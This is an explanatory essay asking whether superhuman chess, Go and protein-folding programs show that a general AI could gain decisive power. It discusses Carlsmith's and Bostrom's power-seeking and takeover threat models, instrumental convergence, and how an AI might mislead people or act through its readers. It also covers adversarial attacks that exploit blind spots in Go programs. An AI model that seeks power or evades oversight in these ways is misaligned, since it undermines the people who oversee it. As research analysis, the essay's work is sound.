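# Superhuman narrow AI as evidence about the power of general AI agents

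## Narrow and general AI, and the inference from one to the other

Narrow AI is software that performs only one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein. General AI can do most kinds of cognitive work, including work it wasn't specifically built for. Narrow systems have already overtaken people in some fields. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs for Go and structural biology followed about two decades later.

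None of these programs gained power in the world. Some writers think this suggests that a general AI might not gain decisive power either, however far it surpassed people. Others think narrow systems are the wrong kind of system for testing that question. Judging between these views requires knowing what the programs do.

### How a chess or Go engine picks a move

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, its Japanese relative. No computer can work backwards from every possible ending to find the perfect move, as *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) points out, so an engine has to estimate instead.

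Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the engine Stockfish did this in 2016:

1. It evaluates a position. Experts chose features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each feature has a weight, and the weighted sum is the engine's estimate of who stands better.
2. It searches ahead through moves, replies and replies to replies, and evaluates the position at the end of each line. It assumes that each side will choose what is best for itself, and it drops any line that is provably worse than one it has already found.
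3. It plays the move that leads to the best position it can force.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, follows this outline without the human expertise. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each legal move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search then explores many possible continuations. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has tried less often. At the end, it ranks the available moves by how often it explored them.

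The network starts out random and improves by self-play. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, records the result z and the search's preferences π, and adjusts the network to shrink the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from what the search preferred, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. Because the search looks further ahead than the network can alone, it gives the network better move probabilities to learn from, and the improved network makes the next search better. The training uses no human chess knowledge beyond the rules.

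AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80 thousand positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. The same algorithm beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind Go program by 60 to 40.

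### How far ahead of people the engines are

These were matches between programs. For the distance to human players one needs the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker's, the weaker player can expect

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With no gap the formula gives 0.5. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(800/400) is 100, and the expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. The weaker player gets roughly one point in a hundred games, which could be a single win or two draws.

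Magnus Carlsen holds the human record Elo rating of 2882, and the essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700. The gap of 818 points implies an expected score of about 0.009 per game for Carlsen at his peak. The psychologist Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts the best engines only "above 3600", and at exactly 3600 Carlsen's expected score would be nearer 0.016. Both expected scores are approximate, because Elo ratings are comparable only among players who meet one another, and high-profile matches between people and machines more or less ended with Deep Blue.

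The formula also has a ceiling. Going from an even match to a 200-point advantage raises the stronger side's expected score by 0.26, while going from an 800-point advantage to a 1,000-point one raises it by less than 0.01. The gain shrinks because nobody can score more than every available point, so the shrinkage by itself is no evidence that extra skill brings little benefit in any wider sense.

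### What AlphaFold does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to know this shape because it helps explain how the protein works. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino-acid sequence, using a method described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The program takes the sequence together with similar sequences from related proteins. One part of the network computes from these how each pair of amino acids is related, and another part converts those relations into positions in space. The network feeds its output back in several times to refine it. The result is the coordinates of all atoms except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable the prediction is for each amino acid.

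In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP14, a blind test of predicting protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review, reports that AlphaFold scored 244.0 on the organisers' summed score and the runner-up scored 92.1. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, two of AlphaFold's developers, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

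AlphaFold is superhuman in a different sense from chess programs, because its lead over people is in speed and coverage. Its rivals at CASP14 were other programs, and without such programs, people must determine structures in a laboratory, which takes months or years for each one. In most cases, AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the experimental structures, but no better. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that after decades of work, laboratories had determined the position of only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold also learned from the structures those laboratories had solved, whereas AlphaZero needed no human games.

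### Terms

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, dates the dramatic advances in narrow-purpose AI to the past decade and those in general-purpose AI to the last several years. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, objects that the usual contrast between narrow and general AI confuses a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. AlphaZero illustrates the difference. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program both general and strong, because one learning method mastered three games. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play Go. "Narrow" and "general" refer here to what a finished system can do, so each trained copy of AlphaZero is narrow.

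A system is agentic if it chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction. To do that well, it needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the results of its actions. This model may cover only a game board or extend to the wider world. A system has strategic awareness if its world model includes people, institutions and its own place among them. Carlsmith suggests testing for this by asking whether the system could answer, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

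A system can have some of these properties without the others. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning requires only that a system make and execute plans, based on a model, in pursuit of objectives, so AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo both qualify. But AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. AlphaFold is hard to call agentic at all, because it returns one answer per protein sequence rather than taking a series of actions that build on one another.

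Skill also differs from power. Skill is how well a system performs its task, apart from the resources and access it has. Power, in Carlsmith's rough definition, is the type of thing that helps all sorts of agents pursue all sorts of objectives, such as money or control over other people's decisions. Decisive power, the extreme case, is the ability to get one's way against the combined resistance of everyone else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, similarly split "intelligence" into capability and power. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even in a world with advanced AI.

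Not every skill is a plausible way to gain power. Carlsmith uses "advanced capability" to mean outperforming the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", and he lists scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Chess is not on the list, and being the world's best player would not much help someone who wanted to rule a country. Predicting protein structures is one small part of scientific research.

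### The inference in steps

Sanders, in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, proposes using narrow systems such as chess programs to preview a superintelligent general AI. The essay is an excerpt from a longer report, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, begin with a ten-dollar calculator, which does sums beyond any living person but has made nobody fear a takeover. They see chess and Go as broadly similar cases, but grant that game programs give more cause for concern because they need no human partner, even their makers do not fully understand how they work, and their training can reward moves that look bad at first but help much later.

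What happened in chess itself was undramatic. Professionals adopted the engines as training aids, and Stafford observes that more people play the game than ever. Stafford's own moral concerns work and meaning, and has little to do with takeover, but the observation is the sort of fact on which the wider inference rests. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold far exceed people at their tasks.
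2. None of them gained comparable power in the world.
3. So skill, even skill far beyond the human level, does not readily become power.
4. So a superhuman general AI may not gain decisive power either.

Hardly anyone disputes the facts in 1 and 2, provided "exceed" covers AlphaFold's speed as well as the engines' strength. The inference from them is more doubtful, because even if 3 holds for the skills in these cases, 4 extends it to a system with many more skills, including the ones on Carlsmith's list. The conclusion in 4 is only a modest "may not", and supporting "will not" would take much more argument.

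Three positions divide over these steps:

- The objection that narrow systems had no goals beyond their task, no model of the wider world and no means of acting in it attacks the move from 2 to 3, because such systems would have stayed powerless however much skill could do for an agent able to use it.
- The argument that returns to skill diminish, which Sanders makes from AlphaZero, defends 4 by a route that does not need 2, since it holds that even inside chess great superiority runs into limits and that a general AI would run into limits of the same kind.
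- The argument that human operators supplied the missing agency defends the move from 2 to 3, on the ground that an operator (the person or organisation that decides what a system is used for and acts on its output) had goals, knowledge of the world and access to it, and still gained no decisive power.

Barak and Edelman discuss a future case related to the last of these. They think the contest that matters is between an AI with its own long-term plans and people using AI tools that have no such plans.

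### Two things the cases might be evidence of

People who argue from chess to general AI are often answering different questions. One is whether skill leads to power at all. A case is evidence about this only if the system, alone or with its operator, could have gained power, which requires the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out. A chess engine alone on a server lacks that ability, so making it a thousand Elo points stronger would not change anything outside chess.

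The other question is how much outcomes improve as skill grows, or what the returns to skill are. Returns diminish when each further gain in skill adds less. The engine's lack of ambition doesn't matter here, because answering the question only requires the same task performed at several levels of skill, or contests between unequal sides from unequal starting positions, and chess has plenty of both. Silver and colleagues measured how the strength of AlphaZero and Stockfish rose with thinking time, and found that AlphaZero gained more from it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* uses this kind of evidence to argue that luck, or a small asymmetry between the sides, can let an ordinary human beat a superintelligence.

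A chess engine can be a good measure of how much skill helps in chess even if it is a poor test of whether skill leads to power. Applying that measurement to the wider world is harder. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the best possible result is a single point. None of these conditions would hold for a general AI trying to get its way among governments and companies, and their absence could make extra skill either more or less useful than it is in chess.

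## The objection that narrow systems had no goals, world model or outside reach

The objection that chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold had no goals, world model or outside reach assumes that gaining power requires a goal that power would serve, a model of the world that shows how to get power, and some means of acting on the world. A car without wheels stays where it is however strong its motor, so its failure to move isn't evidence that the motor is weak.

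If goals, a world model and outside reach are each necessary for gaining power, a system that lacks just one of them will gain none, however skilled it is. Its record would be the same whether skill is very useful in the world or almost useless, so the record should barely change anyone's estimate of how useful skill is. The objection therefore depends on exactly what each system lacked and whether power really requires it.

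### Why power needs a goal

A system without objectives has no reason to favour actions that bring it more power. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas the agent would work against the people trying to stop it. He also imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. This may do serious harm, but only through the control the AI already has, and the AI doesn't try to keep that control when engineers step in.

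Making a narrow system more skilled does not give it a goal. If AlphaFold instantly predicted the correct coordinates for every amino-acid sequence, its output would still be a list of positions in space. No level of accuracy would make the program start doing something else, because a perfect prediction leaves nothing to improve. A biologist could do a great deal with such a program, but the goal would be the biologist's.

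Carlsmith's standard for having a goal is low, however. The objective need not be long-term, simple, constant or written down as a formula. AlphaZero meets this standard, though thermostats and forest fires do not, so this part of the objection fits AlphaFold much better than game engines.

Power outside the game would even help a chess engine achieve its goal. Engines play better with more thinking time, so an engine with more computers would win more games. This is an example of what Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things tend to help an agent whatever it is trying to achieve. His list, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, is staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. At least the last of these would help a chess engine. It never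 tries to get more chips because its search compares only legal chess moves, so it can neither represent nor take an action outside the game.

### Why power needs a model of the world

To seek power deliberately, a system must be able to predict which of its actions would bring it power. Carlsmith therefore ties his hypothesis to strategic awareness. An incentive to gain money or computing power affects an agent's plans only if the agent's world model includes those resources.

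Carlsmith gives the example of two teams of simulated agents that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek in an environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to seal off their room by locking blocks in place. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. Carlsmith counts this as a rudimentary form of acquiring resources, though he is unsure how much planning it involved. The agents took blocks and ramps because their environment contained little else worth controlling.

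Viruses are an obvious counterexample to the claim that power needs a world model, since they have large effects on the world without one. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to his worry than contamination is, though they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. But being better at chess would not help a program spread like a virus. Decisive power is also more demanding than having large effects, because it means dealing with countermeasures that nobody has tried before, and it is hard to see how a system could keep doing that without predicting what people will do.

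More chess training would not have given AlphaZero a model of society. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's input as an 8 by 8 grid with 119 numbers for each square. These numbers encode where the pieces stand now and where they stood over the preceding half-moves, along with repetitions, castling rights, whose turn it is and two move counters. They contain no information about computers, companies or the person it is playing. However good the network became at extracting information from this input, it would only be improving its model of chess.

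### Why power needs a way to act

An agent with a goal and an excellent model of society still needs some way to affect society. This is a separate condition because Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning doesn't assume any particular opportunities for action, and a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent.

According to McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero's chess network has 73 outputs for each of the 64 squares, one for every way a piece might move from that square. That makes 4,672 possible moves, many of them illegal in any given position. The only other output is an estimate of the game's final result, so the network has no way to act outside the game, such as by sending an email or renting a server.

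Still, the moves do reach people, since professionals train with engines. A system with strategic awareness might use even this limited channel, since Carlsmith's examples of seeking power include misleading people and getting them to act on the system's behalf. A question-answering system that could predict its readers' reactions could act through them for as long as they followed its advice. By contrast, connecting Stockfish to a bank account and a robot arm would do nothing, because Stockfish has no outputs for operating them and no way to predict the results.

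Outside reach is therefore the least fundamental of the three properties. An operator can add it in an afternoon, and it makes little difference to a system that models only a board game but a large difference to one that can predict how people will respond.

### Which skills would count

Carlsmith combines three properties, agentic planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability, and outside reach is not one of them. Advanced capability depends on the skill itself, and chess is not on his list of skills that bring power.

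Bostrom has a similar list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He names six "superpowers", each a field in which a system might far exceed people and gain a strategic advantage from it:

- intelligence amplification, or making itself or other AI systems more intelligent
- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

Bostrom singles out the first because a system that can raise its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. The rest overlap heavily with Carlsmith's examples. Chess is closest to strategizing, which includes overcoming intelligent opposition, but a chess engine can do that only within the game. AlphaFold is closest to technology research, but it automates only one step in one branch of it. Neither program could raise its own intelligence by playing chess or predicting a protein's shape. AlphaZero did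 improve by playing itself, but only at the game it was playing, and DeepMind built and ran the training process.

So the narrow systems also lacked the right kind of skill, which makes the objection stronger than its usual wording suggests. But it shows only that power requires these properties, not that an agent with all of them would become powerful. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, yet none of them gained significant political power. They had goals, they understood the world they lived in, and governments acted on their work. The article's explanation is that turning their ideas into a bomb or a decoded message took vast resources, which other people controlled. Someone who accepts the objection can still think that skill rarely becomes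 power, because cases like these are better evidence for that view than chess engines are.

Narrow systems aren't good evidence for the opposite view either. The newsletter Understanding AI reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would gain control of the world and kill everyone. According to the review, the book repeatedly draws analogies to chess, where programs have beaten the best people for decades. The newsletter replies that chess players start with equal forces, so a small difference in ability can decide the game, whereas an AI trying to take over would start far behind governments and large companies. It adds that a person can avoid losing badly to a chess engine by running a copy of the engine and playing its moves.

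Anyone who rejects the reassuring argument from chess because engines have no model of the wider world should be equally careful with the alarming one. An engine's victories show what it is like to face a much better planner at chess, but they don't show that such a planner can exist for politics or war, or how large its advantage would be.

### What chess networks compute

The objection's description of narrow systems is partly false. An engine that searches is built with a goal and a model, since it computes where its moves lead and chooses those that favour its own side. Carlsmith also mentions MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it.

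It is less obvious whether the neural network inside such an engine does anything like this without search. The network might have learned many rules of thumb, such as the value of a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, and apply them to the current position without representing any future one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, by switching off its search and studying the network that proposes moves. That network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Although it picks each move in a single pass, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

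They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those, and then removed the ones that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

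Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square, which made the following test possible:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, chosen so that the alteration strongly affects Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
3. Copy the values for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

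Copying the values for the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role in the puzzle, the most influential one lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. This transfer depends on one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A simple program that read some of the network's internal values identified the best move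 two turns later with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. Showing that Leela looks ahead in some positions is still enough to refute the claim that the network has no model at all.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the method to longer puzzles. The fifth move in the sequence, counting each side's moves separately, often had a measurable effect on the network's choice. Traces of the seventh move were weak but detectable, and seven moves seems to be near the limit. Cruz also found signs that the network handles more than one line of play at once. When a position had two winning lines and he corrupted the squares that mattered for one, the network often switched to the other. How much the network looked ahead varied a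 great deal with the type of position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) complicates the idea that Leela's network has a goal. The researchers read off which move the network would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move, but the network's final choice was different. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead described by Jenner and colleagues was working normally in them, but the last layers shifted towards safer play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

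The part of the network that estimates the final result preferred the correct move in 97% of these positions, and the search that supplies the network's training targets would have put almost all of its weight on that move. So the pursuit of winning is a property of the whole engine, including its search and its estimates of the result. The part of the network that proposes moves has tendencies that usually serve this goal but sometimes work against it.

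McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and computed the value of many concepts in each position, including those in Stockfish's evaluation and 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. Then they trained simple linear formulas to predict each value from AlphaZero's internal state. For many concepts, this worked better than predicting the value directly from the network's input, which suggests that the network computes something close to them. Early in training, material best explained AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. King safety and mobility became important only later. The method finds correlations, so it can't prove that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose its moves.

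These three concepts resemble the items on Carlsmith's list. Material is a resource, king safety is a kind of self-preservation, and mobility is the number of options a player has. The parallel is loose, but it is consistent with the hide-and-seek experiment. An engine does gather the means to win within the game, which is all its model covers.

AlphaZero's knowledge also goes beyond what people had worked out. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in its games that are absent from human games, and extracted new concepts from the network as example positions. Four leading grandmasters studied these positions, and all four then did better on positions involving the same concepts. This knowledge is superhuman in a fairly literal sense, but it is all about chess. A standard engine does not even represent its opponent as an individual with particular weaknesses, although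 programmers have since built some that do.

### Whether folding models have learned physics

AlphaFold takes no actions whose results it could predict, but it might still have learned how proteins behave. Researchers disagree about whether it has, and the answer affects what kind of superhuman skill AlphaFold demonstrates.

In a cell, a protein's sequence and the laws of physics determine its shape, which is usually one with low energy. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argue that AlphaFold has learned to approximate this energy. They propose that it uses the sequences of related proteins to find roughly the right shape, and the learned energy to evaluate candidate shapes. As evidence, they show that AlphaFold can rank candidate structures by quality.

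Fold-switching proteins are a good test of this account because they can take two distinct shapes, and a program with an accurate model of the energies should find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, found that AlphaFold does this poorly. Even after they combined more than 280,000 predictions, the success rate on one group of these proteins was only 35%, and some of the successes came from structures the program had memorised in training. The review *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* also casts doubt on the account, and suggests that AlphaFold relies on sophisticated pattern recognition.

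Newer programs called co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with a molecule attached to it, such as a drug. In one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules correctly without being told where on the protein they attach, compared with 38% for the best earlier program. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of these models by changing the protein so that the molecule should no longer fit.

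Their first example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three altered versions of the protein, each changing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. The second replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the space where ATP would go. The third replaced each with an amino acid of roughly opposite properties. All four models had placed ATP in its usual site in the original protein. In the altered versions, they mostly still placed it there or nearby, and sometimes they put atoms on top of one another.

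The three versions do not count equally against the models. The researchers also ran physical simulations of each case and calculated how likely ATP was to be bound:

| Version of CDK2 | Probability that ATP is bound, in simulation |
|---|---|
| Original protein | 0.61 |
| Glycine | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Opposite properties | 0.00 |

With glycine, ATP still stays in place much of the time, so a model that leaves it there isn't clearly wrong. The other two versions are the strong evidence, because the models' predictions for them are physically impossible.

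CDK2 was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a protein that was not. Three of the four models again kept the attached molecule almost where it had been, and the fourth had misplaced it even before the protein was altered. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 proteins with attached molecules. In more than half of the cases it had first got right, it predicted the same placement after the binding site was gone. They think this happens because changing a handful of amino acids hardly alters which related sequences and known structures the program looks up, so it receives nearly the same information and gives nearly the same answer.

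The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with groups of increasing positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and another model, Boltz-1, eventually moved the molecule partly out of a site that should repel it. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) reports a similarly mixed result for the newer Boltz-2, using a sampling method that recovers even the rare structures the model can generate. Boltz-2 produced physically reasonable changes of shape but favoured states close to its training data, which Hasyim interprets as a sign of both learned physics and memorisation. Such a mixture would also explain why the accuracy of co-folding models depends strongly on how similar a new case is to the training data, as *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports.

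These programs seem to have learned some physics but to rely heavily on memorized structures. The objection doesn't depend on the exact proportions, since even complete knowledge of protein physics would include nothing about people or institutions. But the tests show that a system can far outperform people on ordinary cases of its task without having learned the principles behind them.

### Blind spots in superhuman play

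Game engines have gaps even in the one small world they model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it is superhuman. They don't play Go well, but they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without computer help.

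Wang and colleagues report that the underlying weakness survived in versions of KataGo trained against the attack, which is the obvious defence. A person who kept losing to the same trick would eventually become suspicious, but KataGo's network does not change between games and has no representation of an opponent who is setting a trap.

Stockfish has a milder weakness, which is that it misjudges some drawn positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes one in which White has extra rooks but can't break through, while Black can move the king back and forth indefinitely. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates it as winning for White until its search looks far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela does no better on such positions, which players call fortresses.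 The flaw persists partly because, according to one commenter on the essay, recognising fortresses has not historically added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter explains that every change to Stockfish has to prove itself in games the program plays against itself.

An engine that mistakes a fortress for a win loses at most half a point, in a position that seldom arises, whereas KataGo loses the whole game to anyone who knows how to exploit its weakness. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* concludes from the fortresses that an AI could defeat humanity while still failing at things that people find easy. That is a fair reading of Stockfish, which beats every human player despite its flaw. The Go result supports a more hopeful reading, in which people find a weakness in a superior opponent and exploit it repeatedly. But the researchers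 found KataGo's weakness by training programs against it while it stayed the same. An opponent with strategic awareness might notice the attempt and stop it. The reassurance people can draw from KataGo is therefore open to the same objection as the reassurance they draw from the powerlessness of chess engines.

### The objection restated

The claim that narrow systems had no goals and no world model is too simple. Game engines have both, and they plan better than any person, but their goals and models cover only the game. AlphaFold makes predictions without having a goal, and its knowledge of proteins is an uneven mixture of physics and memory. None of these systems has strategic awareness or any output that would let it act outside its task. Stated this way, the objection is consistent with the discovery that chess networks look ahead, and it still means that we can't infer from these systems'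 lack of power that skill does not readily become power.

AlphaFold lacks strategic awareness because its task didn't require it, not because anyone removed it as a precaution. Carlsmith observes that many valuable tasks, including translating languages and classifying proteins, seem not to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance reached when he wrote in 2021. He thinks systems without these properties may do much of the work in an automated economy, and may even help people manage the risk from systems that have them. If he is right, the narrow systems' lack of these properties is modest evidence about which systems people will find it worthwhile to build, but the narrow systems don't show how much power a strategically aware system could gain once built.

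## The argument that returns to skill diminish

Chess engines' games show how much skill helps in chess, even if the engines were never in a position to gain power. Sanders uses AlphaZero's games to argue that superhuman skill still has limits.

### What AlphaZero's superiority amounted to

Sanders's Effective Altruism Forum essay, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, begins with physics. ("ANI" and "AGI" are artificial narrow and general intelligence.) No AI, however intelligent, can violate conservation of energy, and any heat engine it builds has the same limit on efficiency as one built by people. Sanders therefore expects its inventions to look like better versions of things people have already considered. He then examines AlphaZero to see whether something similar holds for strategy.

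He doesn't play down the program's strength. If all the world's grandmasters together chose one move a day, he would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before they won one. But he also lists what didn't happen:

- AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. It rediscovered openings that people have played for hundreds of years.
- Its moves are mostly comprehensible. Experts may not see why it preferred one good move to another, but they can usually explain why the move was worth considering.
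- It still lost some games. In 1,200 games against Stockfish, it lost 5 of 600 with White and 19 of 600 with Black.
- Human chess changed only a little. Players learned to push the pawn on the h-file more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent. The quality of moves in world championship games shows no sudden jump in the 2000s or 2010s.
- AlphaZero is superhuman only from an equal start, and should lose to a grandmaster if it begins without its queen.

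Sanders derives the last item from Elo ratings. He puts AlphaZero at about 3500 and a grandmaster at about 2500, and uses Larry Kaufman's estimate that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. He concludes that removing the queen would cut AlphaZero's effective strength to about 1500. The grandmaster would then be 1000 Elo points ahead, and AlphaZero could expect to score about 0.3 points in a hundred games.

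A drop of 2,000 points, at 200 points per pawn, values the queen at ten pawns. Players usually value it at nine, which would leave AlphaZero rated 1700 and scoring about one point in a hundred games, so the rounding hardly matters. Whether 200 points per pawn still holds for such a large handicap matters more, and the games that engines have since played without a queen are better evidence on that than this calculation.

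Some items on the list don't bear on returns to skill. For example, experts can follow AlphaZero's moves, which is evidence about its methods but not about how often it wins. In Sanders's imagined match, AlphaZero decisively beats the world's grandmasters using openings they know and moves they can mostly explain. In his summary, engines do what people do, only more effectively and consistently, and in chess that is enough to win almost every game.

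As Sanders argues, the familiarity of AlphaZero's play is therefore a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would work by something like magic. He expects an AI designing a fusion plant to start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose its experiments well. But an AI could keep to familiar methods and still win by a wide margin.

The claim about human chess is also open to dispute. Stafford cites Strittmatter and colleagues, who measured how often players in 125 years of professional tournaments chose the move that Stockfish ranks best. The share rose throughout, and it rose faster for players born after about 1980, who could train against strong programs at home while still learning. This doesn't flatly contradict Sanders, who looks only at world championship games and allows that progress may have sped up slightly. How much people learned from engines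 is also a separate question from how much the engines' own skill was worth.

### A ceiling in the task

Returns to skill can diminish because a task has a best possible result. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat a child who had learned the right replies. Perfect play at chess may also lead to a draw. Nobody has proved this, but AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 72 of the 100 games in their 2017 match.

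Draws limit how far apart two ratings can be. Suppose the stronger player wins a fraction w of the games and draws the rest. Its average score is (1 + w)/2, and the Elo formula then gives

rating gap = 400 · log₁₀((1 + w)/(1 − w))

AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and lost none, so w was 0.28 and the gap was about 100 points. If it had won only one game in ten and still lost none, the gap would have been 35 points. The gap is zero against an opponent that always finds a drawing move, however much better the stronger player understands the game.

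So far, this has narrowed only the differences among engines. The best engines are still more than 700 rating points above Carlsen's record. Barak and Edelman point out that later versions of Stockfish beat programs of AlphaZero's type, so AlphaZero was not at the ceiling either. The headroom in chess, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one, turned out to be very large. A ceiling would offer people much reassurance only if it were close to the human level in the tasks that bring power.

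### Unpredictability over longer horizons

Barak and Edelman describe how extra skill can stop helping even before results are perfect. The further ahead one predicts, the more the outcome depends on details that nobody can measure well enough. A sophisticated forecast is much more accurate than a rule of thumb at first, but its error grows with the horizon until it is no better, and more skill can't improve it. Their main example is weather, where forecasts become random at about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

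A simple model shows how quickly the returns fall. Suppose that a small error in measuring the present, ε, doubles every d days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = d · log₂(Δ/ε)

If the errors in a forecast double every two days, making the initial measurement twice as accurate extends the forecast horizon by only two days. A forecaster with a horizon of 10 days would need measurements 32 times as accurate to reach 20 days, and 1,024 times as accurate to reach 30. Barak and Edelman don't claim that companies and countries meet the formal definition of a chaotic system, but their argument depends on the same sensitivity to small differences.

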